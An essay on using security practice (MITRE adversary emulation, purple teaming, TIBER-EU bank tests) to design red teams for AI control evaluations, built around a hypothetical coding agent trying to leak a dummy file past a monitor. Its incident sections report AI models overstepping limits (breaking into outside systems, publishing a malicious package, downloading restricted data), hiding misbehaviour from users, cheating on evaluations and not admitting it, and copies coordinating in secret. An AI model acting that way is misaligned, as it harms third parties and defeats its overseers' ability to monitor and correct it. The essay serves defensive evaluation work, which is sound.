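# Adversary emulation and purple teaming as models for red teams in AI control evaluations

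## What adversary emulation, purple teaming and control evaluations are

Adversary emulation tests a computer network's defences by having a friendly team carry out the known behaviour of a particular attacker, or class of attackers, in a realistic order. In purple teaming, attackers and defenders share what they do and see so that they can improve the defences. Both come from computer security, where organisations have long paid people to break into their systems. Control evaluations are newer and come from AI safety. Researchers use them to test whether the safeguards around an AI system would prevent serious harm if the system were trying to cause it.

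Adversary emulation, purple teaming and control evaluations all need someone to play the adversary. Much of the difficulty is in playing that role, and security practitioners have had more time to encounter it than AI control researchers have.

### Red, blue and white teams

The red team attacks and the blue team defends. A third group, usually called the white team, organises the exercise. It sets the scenario, knows what both sides are doing and keeps the test safe and fair. *Finding Cyber Threats with ATT&CK™-Based Analytics* (Strom, Battaglia and colleagues, 2017) describes how the groups divided the work at MITRE, a non-profit US research organisation. The white team wrote the attack scenarios, resolved problems during play and dealt with the administrators of the network, which staff were using for their ordinary work. The red team carried out the scenario and reported any weaknesses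 it found to the white team. The blue team searched the network's records for traces of the attack.

Many large banks, insurers and trading venues in the European Union must undergo related tests under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). The regulation calls the organisers of a test the "control team", a term unrelated to AI control. A "flag" is a key objective in the firm's systems that the red team tries to reach.

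### Techniques and the ATT&CK catalogue

A red team that imitates real intruders needs a description of what intruders do. The usual one is ATT&CK (Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge), a catalogue that MITRE began in 2013 and released in 2015. It grew out of research, started in 2010, on catching intruders who had already got in. Defenders were slow at this. In 2015, organisations took a median of 146 days to discover a break-in, according to a figure from the security company FireEye that Strom and colleagues cite.

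The catalogue has two levels. A tactic is the goal of an action, and a technique is a way of achieving that goal. For instance, getting login details is a tactic, and collecting the passwords stored on a machine is one technique for doing this. The 2017 version had ten tactics, all covering what happens after the break-in. *Bounty Hunter* (Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze, 2026) counts 15, of which two cover the intruder's preparations and one covers the break-in itself.

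Security software already looks for the fingerprints of known malicious files, but an intruder can easily change a file's fingerprint or a server's address. Cataloguing behaviour helps because behaviour is harder to change, since the victim's computers allow only a limited number of ways to do a given task. However, behaviour can be ambiguous, because many techniques are ordinary functions of the operating system. Strom and colleagues give the example of the Windows task scheduler, which administrators use every day to run programs on other machines, as do intruders. One such event proves very little, so defenders have to read it together with what came before and after. Anyone who watches an AI coding agent has the same problem, because editing files and running programs is the agent's job.

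An emulation plan turns the catalogue into a test by giving the red team a sequence of techniques to follow, with tools and goals. MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans* offers a prototype modelled on the intruder group APT3. The red team keeps to techniques the group is known to have used but has some latitude in how it carries them out. Few public reports explain how attackers string techniques together, so even for a well-known group the record had gaps, which MITRE's staff filled from their own red-teaming experience.

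### Three kinds of offensive test

People outside the field tend to call any friendly break-in a penetration test. Strom and colleagues keep three things apart.

In a penetration test, the testers search different types of systems for weaknesses that an attacker might use, and the owner then fixes them. A red-team engagement, in the narrower sense, has a goal, such as taking control of a system that the organisation cannot do without. The team will probably find weaknesses, but only along the path it takes. Adversary emulation tests particular parts of the defence, above all the ability to detect an intruder. The red team imitates the behaviour of one or more known adversaries in small, repeated exercises. It may have an objective, but the organisers care more about how the team pursues it than whether the team achieves it.

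Suppose a company is worried about its payroll system. A penetration tester gives it a list of servers that need repair. A goal-driven red team reports whether it changed somebody's salary, and how. An adversary emulation produces a record of which techniques the company's security staff noticed and which they missed. A good result on one of these tests does not imply a good result on another. For example, the company could repair every server on the list and still have nobody who would notice an intruder using a stolen password.

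These labels are not used consistently. The European test is officially called "threat-led penetration testing", yet the European Commission contrasts it with conventional penetration tests, which often examine a single system in isolation and do not assess an attack on a whole organisation, including its people and processes. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues describe adversary emulation as covering the complete life cycle of an attack, whereas MITRE's 2017 work started with the intruder already inside. It is therefore safer to classify an exercise by what its organisers wanted to find out than by its name.

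A control evaluation does not fit neatly under any of the three. Its main purpose is to find out whether the harm happened, as in a goal-driven test. But its designers also have to specify an attacker, as in an emulation, and they will want to know at which step the safeguards detected the attack.

### Purple teaming

The Commission defines purple teaming as "a collaborative testing activity that involves both the testers and the blue team". This definition does not specify the kind of attack, so a purple team can emulate a known intruder, look for vulnerabilities or test a single alarm.

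Organisers differ over when the red and blue teams should talk. Strom and colleagues treat close contact between them as part of adversary emulation, because the purpose is to improve the defences quickly. MITRE tested its methods in a series of exercises it called cyber games. Under the European rules, the blue team does not know about the main test, and the two teams review the attack together afterwards. The organisers may use purple teaming during the test only if it could not otherwise continue. Secrecy gives a truer picture of how the defenders perform on an ordinary day, but they learn more when the teams share information, and it is hard to do both in one exercise.

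### Control evaluations

These systems are mostly AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system that can perform complex tasks, use tools and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). They therefore put safeguards around them. A typical safeguard is a monitor, often a second AI model, that reviews the agent's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them, to stop the agent before it does harm.

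*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan for such safeguards. The plan has two lines of defence against a misaligned system, meaning one that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. The first is to train the model so that it has no harmful aims. The second is to assume that this training has failed and limit the damage. This second line is called AI control, a narrower term than the everyday sense of being able to steer or stop a machine. It borrows from computer security in treating the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee the company has reason to watch, so the developer restricts the model's access and logs what it does.

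A control evaluation tests the second line of defense. As Shah and colleagues describe it, a red team prompts the model, or trains it further, so that it tries to cause a harmless proxy for the real harm, and then observes how successful the model is. They present this as an extension of earlier AI red teaming, in which testers play a malicious user, to cases where the model itself is the adversary.

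The result of a control evaluation serves as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Shah and colleagues include among such arguments that the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried, and that people would notice the attempt and stop it in time. A control evaluation supports the second argument. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in a passage reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists five possible grounds for confidence about a misaligned model: it cannot carry out tasks on its own, it has sound values, it follows instructions, the oversight of its actions works, or the surrounding system gives it no means of doing harm. A control evaluation provides evidence about the last two, but not about the model's values.

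### Why someone has to play the attacker

Researchers also run a simpler kind of test, in which they leave the model as it is and watch what it does. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research of their own accord. Such a test can catch a model that misbehaves when it gets the chance. It is much less reliable at catching a scheming model, which the Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* describes as one that knowingly and deceptively pursues an objective at odds with its developer's. A scheming model would have good reason to behave well while it thought it was being tested. Models can now often tell when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and this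 makes the results less trustworthy, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

Asking the model what it did is no more reliable. The AI Security Institute ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated, for instance by looking up answers online. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports the institute's finding that, when testers asked about the cheating, the models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. The institute does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone. But if models with no hidden purpose so often fail to admit cheating, there is little reason to expect an honest answer from one that has something to hide.

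So the evaluators assume the worst about the model's aims instead of trying to determine them. They have a stand-in attacker, which can be a person, program or model, act on those aims, and then check whether the safeguards hold.

From such a test, the developer learns what would happen if the system were hostile, but not how likely it is to be hostile. The result also depends on the stand-in being about as good at the job as a hostile system would be. Shah and colleagues raise this problem for malicious users. They call it naive, without further support, to argue that outsiders would fail to break a company's safeguards because the company itself failed, since an outsider may put in far more effort. Similarly, a stand-in that is clumsier or less persistent than a scheming model may fail where the model would succeed.

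### The example of a coding agent

In a hypothetical example, a software company lets an AI agent work in its shared code repositories. The agent picks up tasks, edits code, runs tests and proposes changes. The company limits what the agent can open and send, uses a monitor to read its actions, and has a few staff investigate whatever the monitor flags. It wants to know whether these safeguards would hold if the agent were secretly trying to do harm.

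The company cannot risk a real leak to find out, so the evaluators plant a dummy file in one of the repositories. The file contains nothing of value, and none of the agent's tasks gives it a reason to send the file anywhere. If the file leaves the company, the evaluators treat that as a real leak.

The parts of the two kinds of test match up as follows.

| Security exercise | Control evaluation | The coding agent |
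|---|---|---|
| Real intruder | Scheming model | The agent, if it had harmful aims |
| Red team | Stand-in attacker | Whoever or whatever plays the hostile agent |
| Security staff (blue team) | Safeguards | Access limits, the monitor, the staff who answer its alerts |
| Organisers (white team) | Evaluators | The people who plant the file and run the test |
| Flag | Proxy for harm | Release of the dummy file |

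The match is loosest in the second row. A security red team consists of people who imitate other people, while the attacker in a control evaluation may be the very model the company wants to guard against, following human red-teamers' instructions to behave badly. The third row also needs some care. A blue team is made up of people who can learn from an exercise and guess that one is under way. A monitor can't guess this unless it is itself a capable model, but its builders can, and they may tune it to the attacks they expect.

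Before the test can start, the company's evaluators have a number of things to decide. The decisions lean on one another, but they come up in roughly this order:

1. What sort of hostile agent should the stand-in play, and what can they base it on, given that no file of past break-ins describes this particular attacker?
2. How much should the stand-in know about the monitor, how much should the staff know about the test, and does the agent begin with access to the repository that holds the file?
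3. How do they get the best possible performance out of the stand-in, so that a weak attack does not pass for a strong defence?
4. Should the red team and the staff who answer alerts work through the attacks together, or should the staff not know that a test is on?
5. How do they stop the people who build the monitor from preparing for the exact attacks that will appear in the final test?
6. How do they make sure that the file gets out, or stays in, because of the safeguards? A broken test environment could decide the matter, and so could a model that recognises the test.
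7. What do they count: whether the file got out, how early somebody noticed, or how many honest pieces of work the safeguards held up along the way?

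## Choosing and describing the attacker

An emulation plan describes one attacker in enough detail for a red team to imitate it. Security teams write these plans from reports of what a particular group has done. Nobody has comparable reports on scheming models, so AI evaluators can use the same format but have to draw the content from other sources.

### How a team writes an emulation plan

Adversary emulation starts with picking an actor to imitate. A company might choose a group that attacks firms like itself. MITRE, which writes emulation plans for others to use, looks for groups that would test defences in an unusual way.

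The writers then collect the public reports on the group and list its techniques by their names in the ATT&CK catalogue. The list can easily be too long for one exercise. Strom and colleagues suggest choosing among behaviours by asking how common each one is, how much damage it would do, whether the defenders already collect the data that would reveal it, and how rarely honest users do the same thing.

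To turn a list of techniques into a campaign, the writers have to put them in an order that leads to a goal, such as stealing a certain kind of document, with each step giving the attacker something the next one needs. Public reports help least at this stage.

The red team also needs tools, but it doesn't need the group's own software. For MITRE's early plans, staff read about what a group's software could do and listed ways to produce the same behaviour with common red-teaming tools. Finally, the organisers set limits. Strom and colleagues want the white team to tell the network's owners and security staff about the exercise beforehand, in case something breaks or a user raises the alarm.

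Each finished plan in the library of ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE's programme for testing security products, has three layers. The first is a summary of the intelligence on whom the attacker group targets and how. The second is an outline of the operation from the break-in to the goal. The third is a set of step-by-step procedures, with one version for people and another that a program can read.

### MITRE's plan for APT29

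Investigators attribute APT29, also known as Cozy Bear, to the Russian government and link it to the break-in at the US Democratic National Committee. The group has operated since at least 2008. MITRE's *APT29 / Cozy Bear / The Dukes Emulation Plan* (2020) has twenty steps, ten in each of two scenarios called Day 1 and Day 2.

The two scenarios reflect the two speeds at which the group works. In its broad campaigns, it sends bait to many people, quickly takes whatever files it can from those who fall for it, and stays only if the victim looks valuable. In its smaller campaigns, it picks the target first and works slowly from the start.

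Day 1 starts when an employee clicks on a disguised program from a mass mailing. The attacker immediately searches the computer for documents and sends them out, which is the second of the ten steps. After seeing that the victim is valuable, the attacker switches to quieter tools, removes traces of the original entry and sets up two ways of getting back in. The attacker then steals passwords, records the screen and keystrokes, and moves to a second computer to take more files. At the end, the first computer restarts, its user logs in, and the attacker's hidden programs start again.

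Day 2 begins with a message written for a particular target. The attacker's program checks that it is not running on an analyst's test machine before it sets itself up on the computer. The attacker then studies the computer, gains administrator rights, steals passwords and reaches the server that manages accounts for the whole network. The attacker collects email and files and moves them to public cloud storage only in the eighth of ten steps. After deleting the traces and waiting for a restart, the attacker uses material stolen earlier to enter another computer and create a new account.

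Defenders facing the fast theft have many signs to notice but very little time. In the slow operation they have time, but each act is small and easy to explain away. A defence could do well against one attack and badly against the other, and a single scenario at an average speed would not resemble either.

MITRE lists the intelligence behind each step, which comes from published reports and from contributions by companies such as Kaspersky and Microsoft. For the document search, it cites reports that one of the group's programs stole files whose types matched a list, but it based the check for a test machine on a sample from VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files. The Day 1 story combines five families of the group's software, so it does not re-enact a single break-in. MITRE offers the plan for tests "in the spirit of" APT29, and only where the red team has explicit permission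 in advance.

An AI evaluator can copy most of this layout. A hostile coding agent might send out the dummy file during its first task, or it might do honest work for weeks while waiting for a good moment. These two behaviors need separate scenarios for the same reason that APT29's two speeds do. The column that gives evidence for each step is much harder to fill.

### How closely to script the red team

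A plan can specify every command or only the goal. Strom and colleagues allow a full script but do not require one. They want the plan to give the red team enough detail to direct it and enough freedom to try variations the blue team may not have considered. In one of their example scenarios, a chart marks some techniques as necessary for the objective and others as suggestions. The red team can run a shallow test with the necessary techniques, or a fuller test in which it also improvises.

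With a strict script, the organisers can repeat the same attack after the defenders make a change. If the blue team misses the attack in March and catches it in June, the defences have probably improved. A free red team doesn't allow the same comparison, because it may have attacked less well in June. But a scripted team will find only the weaknesses that its scriptwriter had in mind.

Strom and colleagues deal with this by giving the red team more freedom to depart from the script over time. In their first example scenario, the intruder uses utilities that come with Windows. In the second, they assume the blue team can detect most of that activity. The red team keeps the same goal and order of steps but uses PowerShell, which is also built into Windows, because recent threat reports had shown intruders adopting it. Once the defenders can handle the known behaviour in general, the red team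 "must also be free to expand beyond pure emulation". The white team chooses which new behaviour to test because it knows where the defenders' gaps are.

The company with the coding agent needs both kinds of attack. Rerunning a few fixed attacks whenever somebody changes the monitor would show whether the change broke anything. But fixed attacks are poor evidence for a safety case, because a scheming model would not follow the company's script. For the safety case, the evaluators should fix the goal and the rules and let the stand-in choose how to attack.

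### What emulation misses

Emulation can reproduce only attacker behavior that someone has detected and reported. The record is therefore likely to be least complete for the most careful attackers, who are harder to notice. Strom and colleagues do not present ATT&CK as a complete list of attacker techniques.

According to MITRE, APT29 gradually modified the tools it used in targeted campaigns to try to evade published intelligence about its operations. A plan built on that intelligence may therefore describe behaviour that the group has since dropped because it was made public. MITRE published its APT29 plan in 2020, and the "more recent" behaviour in the plan's second scenario dates from 2016 onwards.

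Software can fill some of the gaps. *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) describes MITRE's Technique Inference Engine, a machine-learning model that takes the techniques investigators have found and suggests others the intruder probably used. MITRE plans to build it into a tool for mapping attack sequences, partly so that teams can write emulation plans faster. The engine learned from reports, so it helps when one report leaves out a step that others contain, but it can't do much about a step missing from all of them.

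Despite these objections, there is a good case for emulation. The exercise is repeatable and allows comparison. MITRE's plan came out of a round of ATT&CK Evaluations, which tested security products by an openly published method. If each vendor had faced a different improvised attack, buyers would have learned little from the results. The plan is also based on documented attacks, so when a vendor complains that one is unrealistic, the organisers can point to the investigator's report describing it.

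Real intruders also behave fairly consistently, so a defence that fails against last year's methods is likely to fail against a real attack soon. Emulation therefore sets a minimum standard, and an organisation that passes has learned only that it can cope with the attackers it already knew about.

### Why the gap is wider for AI

Investigators have plenty of material on AI-assisted attacks, but in all of it a person chose the target and had the motive. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries. They combined these with other incident data to identify seven typical attack chains, such as phishing and malware, and asked at which stages AI would save an attacker the most effort. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026)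 collects case studies of operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

There is no such record for a model that conducts a campaign for hidden aims of its own. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence that deployed frontier models could suddenly begin significantly harmful scheming, and called this a future risk. The company later monitored coding agents that its own staff used, which is close to the situation in the running example. IT Brief UK reports that about 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate red-teaming. No real conversation reached the highest level, meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model that schemed well would be the one most likely to escape the monitor, so the lack of such alerts does not prove that no scheming took place.

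A security team emulates APT29 to learn how it would do against APT29, whereas a control evaluator wants to be able to say that the safeguards would hold against anything the model might try.

Let *h*(*s*) be the probability that harm occurs when the attacker follows strategy *s* against a given set of safeguards. Adversary emulation estimates *h*(*s*) for a strategy that somebody has seen, while a control evaluator wants the maximum of *h*(*s*) over every strategy the model could carry out. That maximum is at least as large as the value for any strategy the red team tries, so one strategy that reliably works is enough to show that the safeguards are inadequate. Failed attempts, however many, do not put an upper bound on the maximum by themselves, and are informative only if there is reason to believe that the red team's best strategy was about as good as the model's.

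Realism therefore matters less. Even if a stand-in gets the dummy file out in a way that no intruder has ever used, the company has to take the result seriously if the coding agent could have done the same.

### Published incidents as a substitute

AI companies have started to publish detailed accounts of models taking unauthorised actions. In September 2026 Anthropic released *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security exercises. Each model was given a fictional target and a secret to retrieve from it. Each was also told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

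The seven runs each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. It decided early on to publish a malicious software package that it expected its target to install. Publishing required an account, and it kept trying for well over a thousand actions before it got one. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. A red team that gives its stand-in attacker only an afternoon assumes less persistence than models have already shown.

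The four cases provide little information about other attacker attributes. Each run involved a single copy of Claude. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

OpenAI's cases supply some of the remaining details. The company had published 19 by October 2026, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, an internal model got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, while its written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (IT-Online, 2026) lists six of the earlier cases. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model added instructions to their own working summaries to conceal mistakes or misbehaviour from the user. In another case, models working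 on separate training tasks used an internal software repository as a message board while they looked for missing files. Coordination can also happen on a much larger scale. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages before and during the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, about 700 of which took part in the attack.

Models have shown persistence, some concealment and a lot of coordination, though no single case showed all three. An evaluator who built an attacker from these files would still face several problems.

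Detection is again a problem, since companies can learn of incidents late or miss them in a first search. The four cases OpenAI added in October had all happened in June, and the company did not know about three of them until August or September. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. The company found its fourth case, from January 2026, only when it searched that set. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI warns that its reports do not show how often misalignment occurs.

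A more serious problem is that these models were mostly trying to finish a task, which limited what they did. Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 case from partway through with small changes. When one added line made it unmistakable that the target was on the public internet, the model never continued with its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the scope of the exercise stopped it 90% of the time if that was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time if three turns had passed. A scheming model has no obvious reason to stop when it learns that the harm is real, so evaluators who model a stand-in on these incidents need to leave out this tendency to stop.

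Motives are hard to determine in any case. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had withdrawn that judgement, and it now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic still describes some of its evidence as weak, even though it had the full transcripts and could rerun the models and examine their internal activity.

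Incident reports also go out of date quickly. In a reconstruction of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the later Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly about 30% of the time. The company with the coding agent may well be using a model that no incident report covers.

Incidents are therefore best used to set minimums. If a model has worked on one goal for 34 hours, a stand-in that stops after two is too weak. The incidents do not show the most a hostile model could do, or what goals it would pursue.

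### Pessimistic assumptions as a substitute

Control evaluators can instead do without a record. They already assume the worst about the model's aims, and they can do the same for its other attributes, for instance by assuming that it is willing to wait and will cooperate with its copies if it can. They do not have to predict whether these assumptions are true. If the safeguards hold against an attacker at least as strong as the real model in every respect, they should hold against the real model too.

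It is hard to decide how capable the attacker should be. An attacker with unlimited skill and time and complete knowledge of the safeguards will beat almost any defence, and the company learns nothing from a test whose result is certain. Assuming too strong an attacker can also cost the company money, since it might restrict a useful agent to guard against something no model can do. Disagreements about assumptions are also harder to settle than disagreements about reported attacks. If one engineer thinks the attacker should know the monitor's design and another does not, neither can point to a record of a past attack as evidence.

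Nobody has observed the coding agent as an attacker, but the company can test how well it writes code, finds security flaws and carries out long tasks. If the testers got the model's best work out of it, those results set both a minimum and a maximum for the stand-in's skill. Tests of ability don't reveal the agent's aims, so the evaluators should make a pessimistic assumption about them and record it.

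Given the evidence above, I think evaluators should base the attacker mainly on pessimistic assumptions. Incidents are more useful for checking those assumptions. If evaluators assume that copies of the agent cannot communicate, and OpenAI has published a case in which copies did so through a repository, the assumption is wrong or at least needs a technical argument to support it. MITRE's practice of putting the evidence beside each step is therefore worth keeping. In a control evaluation, the entry might be a published incident, a measurement or the word "assumed".

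### Outside intruder or insider

A coding agent already has an account, permissions and a reason to be in the repository, whereas APT29 has to trick somebody to get access. In this respect, Google DeepMind's comparison with an untrusted insider fits well.

MITRE has been building a record for insiders like the one ATT&CK provides for intruders. Its Insider Threat TTP (tactics, techniques and procedures) Knowledge Base collects techniques that insiders have used, drawing on cases contributed by practitioners in several sectors. Sundar notes that such practitioners previously had no common language for sharing what they had seen. The collection includes dozens of sequences made up entirely of steps that looked harmless, such as compressing files or checking a computer's network settings.

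*Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026) calls steps like these ambiguous techniques, meaning that their observable characteristics are not enough to determine intent. To judge intent, the defender needs context, which can be the circumstances around the act, the chain of events it belongs to, or details of the act itself. Cunningham and Feffer work out the smallest set of records that would supply this context. A source of records qualifies only if it helps to tell malicious from benign activity precisely, promptly and robustly enough to justify the cost of collecting it. They also group techniques by the attacker's objective, since attackers use techniques in combination. MITRE plans to apply the method to its insider cases during 2026.

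Nearly every technique a coding agent might use in an attack could also be part of honest work. If it opens a file in another repository, it may be looking for the dummy file or checking how another team solved the same problem. A log entry with the file's name is not enough to tell which. The evaluators would also need the text of the task, what the agent did before and after, and what it changed as a result. When they describe the attacker, they should write the honest version of each expected step beside it. If the company's logs cannot distinguish the two, the evaluators can identify that weakness before running the test.

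Researchers have also tested insider emulation on real data. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a project funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, as part of a programme on detecting insiders. A red team inserted malicious behaviour into records of what a real company's employees did on their computers, and a separate team from the technology company SAIC and four universities tried to find it. Over two years, the project developed 16 algorithms that looked for unusual activity in individual behaviour, sequences of events and the relationships between people and machines.

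*Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, by Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues, describes a red team that based its scenarios on documented types of insider, such as a disgruntled employee who sells protected information. The team wrote the cases as episodes of a fictional crime series so that each insider had a plausible story. For each scenario, it looked for real users whose behaviour already resembled the character's, then created the traces the crime would have left and added them to those users' real records for a given month.

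AI evaluators could directly copy two features of this design. First, the attacks were mixed in with ordinary work, which has its own oddities, so an algorithm that flagged every unusual act would have overwhelmed its users with false alarms. Second, the people who wrote the attacks did not build the detectors. The company could do something similar by inserting traces of a hostile agent into its honest agent's logs and checking whether the monitor finds them.

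However, the crime in the study existed only as inserted records, so nobody had to get past a locked door or change plans after a failure. The method tests whether a detector would notice a given set of traces, but not whether an attacker could have committed the crime or whether staff would have stopped it in time. To answer those questions, the stand-in has to act in a working environment.

The comparison with an employee has limits too. MITRE's insider work includes "observable human indicators", attributes of a person that help to explain the technical evidence. A coding agent has no personal circumstances for a colleague to notice, but the company can record everything it does and often read its reasoning. An agent can also run as many copies at once, and it does not risk prison. It may not remain an insider either, and can come to behave like an ordinary intruder. In the Mythos 5 case,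 the model started with the access the exercise gave it, then used credentials leaked by one of the outside systems to enter a security company's database.

The insider is the better starting point, because an insider's access resembles the AI's and evaluators will expect harmful acts that look like ordinary work. But the insider is a poor guide to ability, since a typical dishonest employee is not a skilled hacker and can't work for 34 hours without a break. For skill and persistence, the slow half of the APT29 plan, with its long preparation and late theft, is closer to what a capable model might manage.

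### The attacker in the coding-agent test

The company's evaluators can now write their description. It fits on a page, and the last column does the job of MITRE's cited intelligence.

| Attribute | The hostile coding agent | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | To get the dummy file out of the company without anyone stopping it. It has no interest in other damage. It does its assigned work well whenever that helps it to keep its position. | Assumed. The published incidents do not show a model with an aim like this. |
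| Access | The accounts, tools and permissions that the agent has in its normal job. It must obtain anything further during the test. The evaluators settle separately which repository it starts in. | The company's own records, and the insider model. |
| Knowledge | It knows the code, the company's usual way of working and the fact that a monitor reads its actions. How much it knows about the monitor's design is a separate decision. | Partly the agent's job, partly assumed. |
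| Skill | As good at coding and security work as the best performance that testers can get from the same model. A typical employee's ability is not the limit. | Measured on the model. |
| Patience | In one scenario it acts during its first task. In another it does honest work over many tasks, abandons attempts that look risky and tries again. It can stay with one attempt for at least 34 hours. | The two speeds in MITRE's plan. The hours come from the longest runs that Anthropic reported. The waiting is assumed. |
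| Coordination | Copies of the agent that use the same repositories can leave each other messages and divide up the work. They do not recruit human staff. | The message-board case that IT-Online lists. The limit on recruiting staff is a choice about scope. |

For the patience row, the evaluators should check whether the agent can leave notes for itself, for instance in the repository or in the summaries it writes to continue long jobs. Many agents start each task with no memory of the last one and cannot wait for weeks without such notes. If the agent has nowhere to leave them, the evaluators can drop the slow scenario and record why.

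The description also needs the limits that any emulation plan has. The stand-in may touch only the systems on a written list and may try to remove only the dummy file, and the organisers can halt the test at any time. Anthropic's four incidents are a good reason to enforce the list technically, since all the models involved had been told they had no internet access.

If this attacker wins, the evaluators can rerun the test with one assumption weakened at a time to find out which one made the difference. For example, they can use a single copy of the agent instead of several. Suppose the file gets out only when copies can exchange messages. The company can then consider blocking the messages. If it decides instead that the agents could never have communicated in the first place, it will need to defend that claim.

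## Setting what each side knows and where the attacker starts

The company's description of its hostile coding agent left open how much the agent knows about the monitor and which repository it starts in. Organisers of security tests on European banks settle similar questions in writing before the attack begins. Their handbook, the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), explains how to attack a bank's live systems safely. TIBER stands for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red teaming. Adopting the handbook is voluntary, but the European Commission modelled its binding 2025 regulation on it.

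### Who knows what in a bank test

A control team inside the bank runs the test and knows all about it. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), this team should be as small as possible and work separately from both the attackers and the defenders. Some of its members need senior positions in the bank's chain for reporting security incidents, because otherwise the team might not hear that somebody had noticed the attack.

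The blue team learns about the test only when the attack phase is over. The ECB defines the blue team as everyone at the bank and its suppliers who is not on the control team, so the test can reach the help desk as well as the security analysts.

An outside intelligence provider studies the bank for about four weeks. It looks for information an attacker could find, such as leaked passwords. It also works out which groups are likely to attack and proposes scenarios. The testers turn the chosen scenarios into a plan. One company may supply both the intelligence and the testing, but the European Commission requires it to keep the two staffs separate. The testers therefore don't decide alone what a realistic attacker would know.

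The testers must meet strict experience requirements. They know which systems they are targeting and have read the intelligence report, but they often do not know the bank's security controls. EU law bars banks that the ECB classes as significant from using their own staff as testers, and the ECB discourages other banks from doing so. One of its reasons is that internal testers already know what the bank can detect, which changes the test.

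The supervising authority appoints a test manager, who approves the attack plan and follows progress every week but is not responsible for the outcome. The test manager can invalidate the test if the bank breaks the rules or does not take part in the right spirit. The ECB's examples include foul play, gross negligence and a loss of secrecy. The bank may still continue the test to learn from it, but it will not receive the attestation, a certificate that other European authorities recognise. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, which covers significant banks, also allows the ECB to end the test and make the bank repeat it.

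The attestation certifies that the test was sound. A bank can do badly against the attackers and still get one, so it has little to gain from a weak attack. The evaluators at the company with the coding agent, however, want a result they can use in a safety case, which gives them a reason to overlook a half-hearted attack. No central bank will send them a test manager, but the company can give someone outside the project full access to the test and the power to reject the result.

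### Why the defenders must not know

The European Commission's reason for keeping tests secret is that staff who know about a test are likely to be more observant than on a normal working day, which alters the outcome. This makes the bank look better defended than it is, because an analyst who expects an attack may investigate an alert that would otherwise go unread.

Catching the attack is the blue team's job and does not spoil the test. However, the defenders will treat the attack as real, and they may shut down critical servers or call the police. If that happens, the ECB expects the control team's leader to pause the test and deal with the problem while disclosing as little as possible.

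The control team has to know which suspicious events belong to the test, because a real intruder could turn up in the same weeks. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) therefore asks the testers to hand over the domain names, email addresses and file fingerprints they will use, as far as they know them in advance. The company's evaluators need a similar record of everything the stand-in does. The real agent keeps working in the same repositories during the test, so if the monitor raises an alert, they must be able to tell whether the real agent caused it.

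Small details can give a test away. The *TIBER-NO Leg-Up Guidance* (2023) from Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, describes creating accounts in the testers' real names as a typical mistake, because a quick web search then shows the blue team that people with those names work in IT security. Unusual account settings can distort the result in either direction, since the blue team may watch the account more closely or may ignore it as a harmless test account. Norges Bank advises organisers to create accounts through the tested bank's ordinary procedure.

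### Flags, time and a start on the inside

The control team sets at least one flag for each system in the test and agrees the flags with the test manager. A flag might be reading confidential data, altering records or bringing down a service. The testers know the flags from the start, because otherwise the test would partly measure how well they guess what the bank values. The coding-agent test has one flag, the release of the dummy file.

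The testers then have at least twelve weeks to attack. The European Commission based this minimum on experience with earlier TIBER-EU tests and wants it to leave enough time for all three phases, called "in", "through" and "out", in which the testers enter the bank's systems, move through them to the flag, and withdraw. Twelve weeks is reasonable for a human team. Time is a weaker measure of effort for an AI agent, which can work around the clock and in several copies, so evaluators should also set a minimum number of tasks and attempts.

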